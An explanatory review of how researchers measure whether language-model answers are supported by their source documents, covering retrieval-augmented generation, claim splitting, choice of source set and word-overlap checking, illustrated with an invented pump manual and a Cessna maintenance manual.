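# Measuring whether language model answers trace back to their source documents, and what this shows about correctness in technical question answering

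## What it means for an answer to trace back to its sources

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer technical questions from manuals, standards, research papers and company records. They write fluent statements whether or not any document supports them, so engineers and technicians who act on the answers want to know where each statement came from. A common check splits an answer into claims, which are individual statements of fact that can be checked separately, and reports the share that the documents support, called the traceable-fact ratio. This term has no standard definition, and researchers mostly write of faithfulness, groundedness or support rate. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which uses the term "faithfulness", describes the check as a standard way to evaluate text that a model writes from given material.

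### Answering from retrieved documents

The usual set-up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages relevant to the question and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG models that drew on Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of about 100 words. The system turned each chunk and each new question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that a question lies close to the passages likely to answer it. It then picked the chunks closest to the question. A second model took the question together with each chunk and estimated how probable each possible answer was. The system added up these probabilities for each answer, giving more weight to chunks that matched the question well.

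Lewis and colleagues wanted to remedy two weaknesses of a model that has only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights without seeing a document. People can't easily find out where such a statement came from or revise it when the facts change, but they can do both with an index of documents.

Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a RAG system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. They stored every page as an image because technicians depend on diagrams and tables as well as text. For each question, the search step passes the five highest-ranked pages to OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1, which writes the reply. One test question asked for the torque range for half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts. The search step ranked the right page first, and the model answered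 450 to 500 inch-pounds, citing the table and column where the figure appears.

Across 400 test questions, the five retrieved pages included about 93% of the pages that held the answers. One of the failures was a question about removing a VHF antenna. The procedure is on page 337 of the file, but the search step returned page 338, which has only a diagram of the antenna, along with four other pages. GPT-4.1 still wrote a five-step procedure that referred to the figures, but it left out the manual's first step, which is to set the master switch to off. *REMORA* (2026), a design for a voice assistant that recalls its user's own past, summarizes the general finding of earlier surveys: retrieval reduces unsupported statements without eliminating them.

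Errors of this kind matter more in a workshop than in casual use. Aircraft technicians have to follow the manufacturer's manual or other approved data, so they cannot act on a procedure from another source just because it sounds sensible. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about factory documentation, where a wrong torque is an engineering defect and not only a writing flaw. According to *TechRAG* (2026), technical claims in research and development need references that a colleague can verify, and what the claims mean often depends on modelling assumptions and operating conditions.

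Users also want to see how a system gets from its sources to an answer. *RAGTrace* (2025) reports interviews with seven domain experts. Six did not clearly understand how RAG retrieves knowledge, and all six thought that understanding it would help them trust the output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) includes a study in which eight people checked model answers with different kinds of supporting text. One participant complained that the passages from a RAG search looked like search results, when provenance "should explain why this answer". Participants who had too little supporting text, or none, often fell back on keyword search. Both samples are very small, and greater trust does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

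### A pump manual and two answers

An invented pump manual contains this passage:

> Tighten the M12 housing bolts to 85 Nm. For stainless housings use 60 Nm. Re-check torque after 24 hours of operation.

A user asks for the torque on a stainless unit and receives one of two answers.

- **Answer A** makes five claims: the bolts are M12; tighten to 85 Nm; re-check after 24 hours; 85 Nm is about 63 lb-ft; apply threadlocker.
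- **Answer B** makes two claims: tighten to 60 Nm; that is about 44 lb-ft.

Answer A is wrong because 85 Nm is the manual's general value, and a mechanic who followed it would over-torque the stainless unit's bolts by about 40%. Answer B is right, although it contains much less of the manual's information.

### Supported, correct and used

Traceability, correctness and source use are easy to confuse. A claim is *traceable* when something in the source set supports it, whether or not the claim is true. The source set is the texts or records that a checker compares with the claim, such as the cited page, the retrieved passages or the whole collection. A claim is *correct* when it is true and answers the user's question for the user's case. A source is *used* when it led the model to state the claim.

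An answer can trace back to its sources without being correct, and vice versa. In the table below, the question is about the torque for the stainless pump, and the source set is the documents the search step retrieved.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable** | "Tighten to 60 Nm", with the manual page among the retrieved passages | "Tighten to 85 Nm", straight from the manual page but meant for other housings |
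| **Not traceable** | "Tighten to 60 Nm", from parametric knowledge after the search missed the page | "Tighten to 95 Nm", a figure that appears on no page |

The 60 Nm claim appears twice because traceability depends on the source set, while the right torque for the pump stays the same whatever the search step finds. Real systems also produce correct answers without support. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with known answers, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that can only copy from its passages would score zero on those questions, so they counted this as an advantage, though someone auditing a maintenance record might disagree.

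Sometimes the checker cannot tell whether an unsupported claim is true. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a test item about making sesame milk by grinding the seeds and mixing them with water or other liquids. The annotator noted that this might be correct, but the item is still labeled a hallucination because the passages do not directly give the method. Similarly, the manual does not mention the threadlocker in Answer A, though some pumps may well need it.

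Use is harder to establish, because it depends on how the model produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?". A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same words and the same citation either way. Answer B could also have been produced in either way, and comparing it with the manual would not show which.

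Wallat and colleagues accept a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The Cessna antenna answer appears to meet the causal condition but not the support condition. Ha and colleagues trace its invented steps to page 338, whose diagram could not have supported a written procedure.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) had made a similar distinction a year earlier in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two groups of researchers used the word "attribution" for unrelated things. Researchers working on citations meant finding a source that supports the output, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. Those working on training data meant finding the training examples that influenced the output, which it calls contributive attribution. A lawyer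 checking a generated contract against local law needs only corroborative attribution, and the supporting text need not have been in the training data. Someone trying to fix a model that keeps making the same mistake needs contributive attribution to find which training examples influenced the mistake.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary developed in several fields at once, and the same word often names different properties. "Hallucination" entered the study of text generation through machine translation. It first meant a translation unrelated to the source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*).

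*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document, and distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents material in the document. For example, given an article about the coming London mayoral election, one system described the candidate Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the document does not contain, such as the year 2016 in another summary of that article. The year was correct, so this was also a *factual* hallucination, the paper's term for content that is unsupported by the document but true.

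To measure how common each kind of hallucination was, three annotators marked up summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. All three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word in 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and in 76.9% of the journalists'. The journalists' figure was high because their "summaries" were the opening sentences of the articles, which often contained true details that the rest of the text did not repeat. In contrast, over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. Unsupported details were therefore more likely to be false in the systems' summaries than in the journalists', even though the annotation scheme gave both groups about the same score.

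Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define a test of whether a source supports a statement, which works for any kind of generated text. They call it Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system supplies a statement *s* and some part *P* of a body of texts, and the statement passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968, but not his age. The claim passes because the hearer can work out his age from those dates.

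Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test. They assumed that the source was a suitable reference and proposed that other measures assess its quality. A claim that repeats an error from a misprinted torque table would therefore pass AIS. "Traceable" has this meaning in the table above, which is narrower than what most people mean by a reliable answer.

These definitions fit chat systems poorly, because people often ask them questions without supplying a document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides hallucination into two types. A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great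 Lakes region of central Africa but the model's summary puts it in mountain ranges. The survey also counts ignored instructions and broken arithmetic as faithfulness hallucinations, so the term covers more than whether a source supports the answer. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) still uses this division.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reject the split. They treat factuality as a separate problem from hallucination because it needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas hallucination concerns only whether the output is consistent with what the model had access to. They keep the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefine them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input.

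Their examples show how much this definition separates hallucination from factual error. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and when asked what location the document gives, it answers Paris. The Games were in fact held in Paris, but the answer is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. If a model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed, the description is an extrinsic hallucination.

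The HalluLens definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model has absorbed its training data and recognises the limits of what it learned, but it is awkward for someone working from a manual. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, the pump manual is enough to class the threadlocker claim as extrinsic. Under HalluLens, the answer also depends on what the training data contain about such pumps, which a user normally cannot look up. Bang and colleagues had to use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. For answers from documents, the older definition is the workable one. A hallucination in this sense is a claim that the model states as fact without support in the source set, even if the claim is true.

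"Faithfulness" and "groundedness" also lack settled definitions, so two products could both advertise 95% groundedness and have measured different things. Many researchers use both terms to mean that the source supports the text. Wallat and colleagues reserve "citation faithfulness" for citations that also reflect what the model used. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy on all questions for which the model had enough information, and grounding as accuracy on questions about a single document, so both measure correctness. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a study of clinical summaries, defines groundedness as a score based on attention, which is how much weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes.

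Liu and colleagues attribute such disagreements to unstated assumptions about what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher would call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would call it true.

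The choice of meaning can greatly change a measurement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions and had people label them for factual correctness. They also had language models label the same answers under two criteria. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it counts as hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is untrue. An otherwise correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated only under the faithfulness criterion.

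On 300 answers written by a small model, Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human labels 144 times under the faithfulness criterion, each time rejecting an answer the human annotator had accepted. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it disagreed 57 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed 46 times under the first criterion and 44 under the second, so models also differ in how strictly they apply the same instruction. The reference answers were short, which left almost any elaboration unsupported, and using a full manual page instead would probably narrow the gap. Valjakka and colleagues object to labels that measure support when a benchmark's stated aim is to measure truth. They don't object to measuring faithfulness in RAG, where evaluators often want to know whether the source supports the answer.

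## Which claims are checked, and against which sources

To calculate the traceable-fact ratio, evaluators must first decide what counts as one claim and which documents may support it. Either decision can change the same answer's score by 20 percentage points or more.

*FActScore* (2023) makes explicit which claims are checked and against which source, and many later methods build on it. It splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. It is usually tested on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. A sentence in a biography can be right about someone's job and wrong about the year. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), checking the two facts separately avoids a subjective "partly supported" verdict.

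### From an answer to a list of claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system that extracts claims in four steps. It takes both the question and the answer as input, and a language model carries out every step after the first.

1. A program splits the answer into sentences. Each sentence keeps some of its neighbours, and optionally the headings above it, as context.
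2. The model drops sentences that contain nothing to check and trims the uncheckable part from mixed sentences.
3. The model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy and which year. If the question and context settle the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards the sentence.
4. The model breaks each remaining sentence into claims that make sense alone, usually with the added context in brackets. For a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

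Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. Many systems also remove duplicate claims at the end, since the same fact often appears in several sentences.

Dropping "uncheckable" sentences is risky with technical answers, because much of a manual consists of instructions. Factcheck-GPT, one of the methods Metropolitansky and Larson compared with Claimify, treats imperatives and questions as non-claims. A filter like this could remove "Tighten the bolts to 85 Nm", the one sentence the mechanic will act on. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with medical advice such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain". They want a splitter to turn such lines into declarative statements. The pump instruction would become "The specified torque for the housing bolts is 85 Nm".

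Claimify discards an ambiguous sentence entirely, even if part of it is clear, so the ratio leaves out claims that the mechanic still reads.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three other methods for extracting claims on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They measured whether each claim followed from the answer and how many of the answer's checkable details the claims covered. For example, a good list of claims from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" includes both numbers and leaves out "iconic".

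| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

The same team developed Claimify and designed these tests, and a language model did most of the judging, so small differences between the methods may not mean much. The number of claims differed much more, with DnD extracting almost four times as many as VeriScore, partly because it found "claims" in 97% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as containing none.

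No rule fixes how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which splits into one claim per state but could also yield "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". These extra claims are easy to support, so they raise the ratio of supported claims.

### Restoring missing context

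Splitting can also remove words needed to judge whether a claim is right. In the pump example, "tighten to 85 Nm" is traceable as it stands, but for this user it means "tighten the bolts of a stainless unit to 85 Nm", which contradicts the manual.

If the checker accepts the conversion to lb-ft, four of Answer A's five claims are traceable before this rewrite and three are traceable after it. Only two are traceable after it if the splitter also turns the conversion into a statement about the stainless unit. Both of Answer B's claims stay traceable.

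The word "stainless" appears only in the question, so a splitter that reads only the answer can't restore it. Splitters' prompts often leave out the question. Metropolitansky and Larson had to add it for four of the five methods they compared with Claimify.

They also propose testing whether a claim lacks context by checking whether adding the context changes the verdict. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly reject the claim. They wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for each version separately and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extraction method, with Claimify at the lower end.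 Some of these differences may only reflect different search results.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep context when extracting claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. *VeriFastScore* (2025) quotes *VERISCORE*'s definition, in which a claim describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as time and place. A sentence giving France's population as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, therefore stays a single claim. But one wrong modifier makes the whole claim unsupported.

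In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) warn against adding too much context to a claim. They want each claim to identify the people and events it concerns and add as little else as possible. Among equally clear rewrites, they choose the one that the most documents would fully support. "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth and club, because many documents about her omit those details. Likewise, if the 60 Nm claim included the pump's serial number, a manual that covers the whole product line would no longer support it.

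Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from extra context by extracting atomic facts from ChatGPT answers and rewriting them with two different prompts. They then generated articles that supported the original fact but not a detail the rewrite had added. In one case, the original fact said that an album came out in 2018, and the rewrite also called it a compilation. A simple rewriting prompt turned 13.4% of claims from supported to unsupported, and a stricter prompt turned 3.9%. After reading these cases, Gunjal and Durrett judged that the rewrite contained too much in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. Because the articles were artificial, the figures show how often a rewrite is vulnerable, not how often it fails in practice.

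*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the checker both the short claim and the rewritten one, but the checker judges only the short one. This helps when the rewrite adds incorrect context. One claim said that a Mexican wrestler began his career, and the rewrite gave him another wrestler's real name. A checker given only the rewrite rejected it, while the DnDScore checker accepted the original claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a similar approach, in which the checker rechecks each atomic fact with the full claim as context.

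*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) breaks a claim into a core statement and separate qualifiers. In the example about France, the core is "France has a population of 64.5 million", and the date and the exclusion are qualifiers. Each part counts as one unit, and the score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. If only the year is wrong, the claim loses credit for that unit but keeps credit for the rest.

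Partial credit makes sense for a population figure with the wrong year, but less so for the pump instruction. "Tighten to 85 Nm" and its qualifier, "stainless housing", would count as two units, so a checker that marked only the qualifier wrong would give the answer half credit, even though a mechanic who followed it would over-torque the bolts.

### How much the splitting method changes the score

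Wanner and colleagues tested different ways of splitting text into claims and adding context, using the same biographies written by 12 language models. With FActScore's original checker, the average score ranged from 33.0% for plain splitting to 47.7% when a single prompt split the text and added context. With the checker that is given both versions of a claim, the average ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%.

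Adding context to short claims from the biographies changed about 16% of verdicts from unsupported to supported and only about 3% the other way. Almost half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun, as when "She has appeared in several television series" became a claim about Susan Sarandon. The checker was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have resolved the pronoun without the rewrite. In the pump example, adding context has the opposite effect, because a different torque value applies once the missing word is restored.

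The MedScore experiments used medical advice, which is closer to a manual. Huang and colleagues took 300 doctors' replies from Reddit and had a language model expand them with explanations and empathetic remarks. They used three methods to split the expanded answers into claims, then checked the claims against either the doctor's original reply or passages from medical literature. The same model checked the claims throughout this comparison.

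| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Supported by the doctor's reply | Supported by medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The low scores for FActScore's claims came largely from how poorly it split answers into claims. Two annotators read the claims from a small sample of three answers and judged only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39. For example, FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare" from a sentence that begins "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and never asserts that they are.

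VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the averages leave those answers out, so its high scores are not simply a sign of better claims. A developer could get a higher score just by switching splitters.

Repetition also affects the score, because each copy of a claim counts again. The effect is largest when the repeated claims are unusually easy or hard to support. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), annotators who did not know which method had produced each list found that FActScore's claims were complete but almost never free of repetition. Removing duplicates doesn't necessarily change the score much. When Wanner and colleagues used a filter that cut the average plain claim list from about 43 claims to 24, the score fell by less than one point, and the largest fall for any method was just under four points.

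A splitter can also correct a mistake in the answer unnoticed. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of an answer with a false statement about Lanny Flaherty's birth. If the splitter replaces it with his actual date of birth, the checker finds support and the answer gets credit for a fact it did not contain. Evaluators therefore need to compare the claims with the answer as well as with the sources.

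Careful splitters rarely make such mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that could not be understood on their own. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, and correcting them barely changed the scores. Methods can still disagree, because two lists of claims can both be faithful to an answer but differ in length and score.

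It may be better to check a short answer whole than to split it into smaller claims. Liu and colleagues tested this on short claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. Checking each claim whole scored 86.2 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. The gap was wider with a smaller model, at 87.6 to 83.5. In *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore-style splitting raised accuracy on three of four datasets, but on all four it made the scores worse at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. A one-line torque answer may not need splitting, as long as the checker is also given the question.

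### Conditions, tables and other difficult cases

Most of these methods came from work on biographies and general knowledge. Technical documents contain several kinds of statement that are harder to split into separate claims.

Conditions are easy to lose. In the MedScore sample, 17 of FActScore's 75 claims had lost a condition or another necessary modifier. A checker could easily miss a similar fault in Answer A, which tells the mechanic to re-check the torque after 24 hours, when the manual says 24 hours *of operation*. A pump that runs eight hours a day takes three days to reach that point. Exceptions are even easier to miss, because they are often in a different sentence from the rule. The manual's first sentence fully supports 85 Nm, and only the next sentence shows that this value is wrong for stainless housings.

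Tolerances and units cause problems when a splitter separates them from their numbers. If a manual gave 85 ± 5 Nm, the claim "the tolerance is 5 Nm" would be useless without the value it applies to. The Cessna manual's torque range for half-inch steel tubing was 450 to 500 inch-pounds, so an answer with the same numbers in foot-pounds would be wrong by a factor of twelve. If a splitter stored the unit as a separate qualifier, that answer could still be scored as half right. A correct conversion, on the other hand, may not appear in the source at all. The pump manual never gives "63 lb-ft", but the figure follows from 85 Nm by arithmetic. A conversion like this would pass the "According to *P*" test of Rashkin and colleagues, as George Harrison's age did.

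A table cell can't be interpreted without its headings, so a complete claim about the Cessna torque has to include the tubing size, the tubing and insert materials, the unit, and any footnote that changes the value. TriQua's qualifiers suit this structure because each heading can become a qualifier.

Splitting a procedure into separate claims loses the order of its steps. "Disconnect the cable" and "set the master switch to off" can both be traced to the source even if the answer puts them in a dangerous order. To check the order, the splitter has to write a further claim, such as "set the master switch to off before disconnecting the cable". Even that doesn't catch a missing step. The Cessna answer about removing an antenna left out the master switch, so there was no claim about it to check.

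Steps in a bulleted list may also depend on the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky and Larson admit that their system can miss this connection. The item "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be a recommendation or a report of what a company has done, and the introductory line may be too far up the page to be included in the model's input. In a manual, that line might be a heading such as "Stainless housings only".

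Claims that something is absent are the hardest to check. If an answer says that the manual gives no torque for titanium housings, the manual is unlikely to contain a sentence that confirms this. A checker who reads only the cited page, or even five retrieved pages, can't rule out a value elsewhere, so they have to search the whole manual to support the claim. The claim may also become false if the source set later includes a separate bulletin on titanium parts.

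### Choosing the source set

Evaluators can check a claim against the passage the answer cites, everything the search step retrieved, documents known to contain the answer, the whole collection, or the open web. These sets mostly get wider in this order, but the search step may miss a document known to contain the answer.

The table below extends the pump example. Suppose the answer cites a passage that ends after the manual's first sentence, and the search step also retrieved the sentence about stainless housings. The company's collection contains an older edition of the manual and a service bulletin.

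| Source set | "Tighten stainless housings to 60 Nm" | "Apply threadlocker to the housing bolts" |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passage | No support | No support |
| Retrieved passages | Support | No support |
| Manual page known to contain the answer | Support | No support |
| Whole collection | Support in the current manual, but the old edition gives 55 Nm | Support in the bulletin, but only for pumps on vibrating pipework |
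| Open web | Support in the current manual, with other values elsewhere | Support in forum posts about other pumps |

A citation can be checked against the cited passage alone, because that is all a reader who follows the citation sees. Checking against all the retrieved passages shows whether the model kept to the material it received. With a wider set of sources, a checker is more likely to find support for a claim, but also more likely to find it in the wrong source. In the MedScore tests, vague claims sometimes passed because they resembled many documents in the medical literature.

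Wider sets of sources also contain more contradictions. *OpenFActScore* lists among FActScore's basic assumptions that pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap. This may be reasonable for a single encyclopedia article, but it fails when a company keeps two editions of a manual. The evaluator then has to remove superseded documents or decide in advance which edition takes precedence.

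A larger collection does not guarantee a higher score, because the checker has to find the right passage in it. In the MedScore table, the doctor's reply supported 93.4% of MedScore's claims, but the medical literature supported only 63.0%. The checker was given only five passages of literature per claim, and Huang and colleagues found that missing passages were the main reason it rejected true claims. The model had also written the answer from the doctor's reply, so the reply supported more of it, including remarks such as "I spoke with your doctor" that no medical textbook could confirm.

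Some evaluations use no documents and ask a language model whether each claim is true. Huang and colleagues tried this with two models on the same set of MedScore claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 70.5% of the claims as true, and a specialist medical model rated 95.1% as true. Neither figure measures traceability, because the models had no source to check the claims against.

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) show in *CANLEGALRAGBENCH* how much the source set matters for answers from a fixed collection. They generated 532 questions based on Canadian court decisions and hired law students and a paralegal to write reference answers. Three RAG systems then answered the questions. A language model judge decided whether the retrieved documents supported each claim and, separately, whether the reference answer did.

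| Model | Supported by the retrieved documents | Supported by the expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76.6% | 43.3% |
| Gemma | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen | 71.0% | 42.0% |

Both columns score the same generated answers. The systems wrote long answers with details that the experts had left out, and they often relied on different court decisions, so the large gap does not mean that a third of the claims were false. A brief source set leaves many reasonable claims unsupported, as did the short reference answers that Valjakka and colleagues used.

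Zhao and colleagues also restricted the search to the documents linked to the expert answers. The share of claims supported by the documents was then 75% to 80%, and the share supported by the expert's answer rose to 58%–63%. These figures do not isolate the effect of the source set, because the models received different passages and so wrote different answers.

The benchmark's list of correct documents was also incomplete. When legal experts read the documents retrieved for 30 of the questions, they found relevant decisions that the benchmark had counted as irrelevant. A claim can therefore rest on a good precedent and still have no support in the listed documents. The same would happen to a torque value taken from an installation guide if the evaluator had listed only the service manual.

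Zhao and colleagues then read 25 sampled unsupported claims from one model in each condition. With the normal search, about 60% of Gemini's unsupported claims combined material from several passages and were worded too differently from the source for the judge to match them. The other 40% were hallucinations. With the restricted search, about 42% of Gemma's were valid background or concluding statements that the documents did not contain, and 58% were hallucinations, including confusion between "shall not" and "may not". From these small samples, they estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinated.

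The models' instructions may explain some of the harmless cases. The models had to begin by introducing the area of law and end with a conclusion, and they could use "very general legal knowledge" as well as the retrieved passages. An evaluator who permits background knowledge has to either exclude statements based on it from the claim list or add a source that covers them.

Some studies check claims against several kinds of source. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the judge both the reference answer and evidence from several rounds of searching. This makes the judge more likely to recognise a true claim. However, a claim can count as supported because it matches the reference answer, which the system was not given, even if no retrieved document contains the claim.

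Keeping the two kinds of source apart makes it possible to find such claims. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) evaluates systems that answer from images as well as text, including charts, slides and scanned manuals. Its "Self-Knowledge" measure is meant to give the share of supported claims that did not rely on retrieval. For scanned manuals and forms, the reported values for three models are between 4.2% and 8.0%.

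The printed formula can't produce these values. It counts claims that are labeled as supported but that no retrieved item supports. The paper's own rule gives that label only if a retrieved item supports the claim, so the result should always be zero. The measure would work with two sets of sources, such as a reference answer to show that a claim is correct and the retrieved items to show whether the search found support for it. A correct answer of 60 Nm would then count as self-knowledge if the search had missed the manual page. The measure would still miss cases like the "Berlin" answer, where a retrieved document may only match what the model would have answered without it.

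An evaluation may check claims against fewer passages than the answering system received. Ji's systems receive up to five text passages and five images for each question, but by default the checker reads only the top three of each. A claim taken accurately from the fourth passage would therefore count as unsupported.

Ji also compares answers written from only the correct evidence with answers written when the evidence includes similar but irrelevant items. With only the correct evidence, about 90% of the claims by one model, LLaVA, had support. The paper's text gives 68% for LLaVA's ordinary answers, but its detailed results show lower figures, mostly between 44% and 66%. As in the Canadian study, changing the evidence also changed the answers. To isolate the effect of the source set, an evaluator has to keep the answers and the claim list fixed and change only the documents the judge reads.

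## How a claim is matched to a source

To decide whether the sources support each claim, evaluators can count shared words, run a small model trained to compare two texts, ask a large language model to judge, or look the claim up in a database. These methods differ in cost and in which errors they miss, but any of them can miss a wrong number, a wrong unit or a missing "not".

### Counting shared words

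The check that needs the least computation measures how much of a text also appears word for word in the source. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) built such a check into an assistant for employees of Bloomberg, the financial data company. They had first run an ordinary RAG assistant for a month with 55 users. It sometimes cited web addresses that the search step had never returned. It also sometimes cited a real document that did not contain the text attributed to it, which they call citation drift.

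EvidenT answers a question in four steps.

1. A search step collects documents from several company systems, such as wikis and policy manuals.
2. A language model copies out the relevant passages word for word, each with the address of its document.
3. A program compares each passage with the document at that address.
4. The model writes an answer from the passages that remain and cites a document after every sentence.

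The comparison in step 3 uses sequences of five consecutive words, called 5-grams:

overlap = (5-grams in the passage that also occur in the document) ÷ (all 5-grams in the passage)

| Overlap with the cited document | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Keeps the passage and its citation |
| Above 0 but no more than 0.7 | Keeps only the matching part, with the same citation |
| 0 | Searches the other retrieved documents and changes the citation if one has an overlap above 0.7; otherwise drops the passage |

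Wrong addresses occurred at step 2 in 24% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and in 13.5% with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The program looks for a better document only when the overlap is exactly zero, which could cause trouble with manuals because they repeat stock phrases. If a passage shares only a five-word warning with the wrong manual, the program keeps the wrong citation and cuts the passage down to the warning.

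Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 real queries from the first assistant's users. They compared it with a prompt that simply asked for citations and with one that asked for a citation after every sentence. These are the results for the larger model:

| | Simple prompt | Citation after every sentence | EvidenT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers citing at least one document on the experts' list | 73% | 71% | 93% |
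| Answers citing an address the search did not return | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Answer's words found in the cited documents | 89% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Answer's 10-word sequences found in the cited documents | 32% | 33% | 98% |

In the top row, which the paper calls "groundedness", an answer passes if it cites any one of the documents that experts listed as sufficient to answer the question. This isn't a traceable-fact ratio, because an answer would still pass if it misstated that document or made several other claims without support.

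The coverage scores in the last two rows also call for caution because, for EvidenT, the comparison includes the copied passages behind each statement as well as the statements themselves. The filter had already matched those passages to the same documents, so near-perfect scores are unsurprising.

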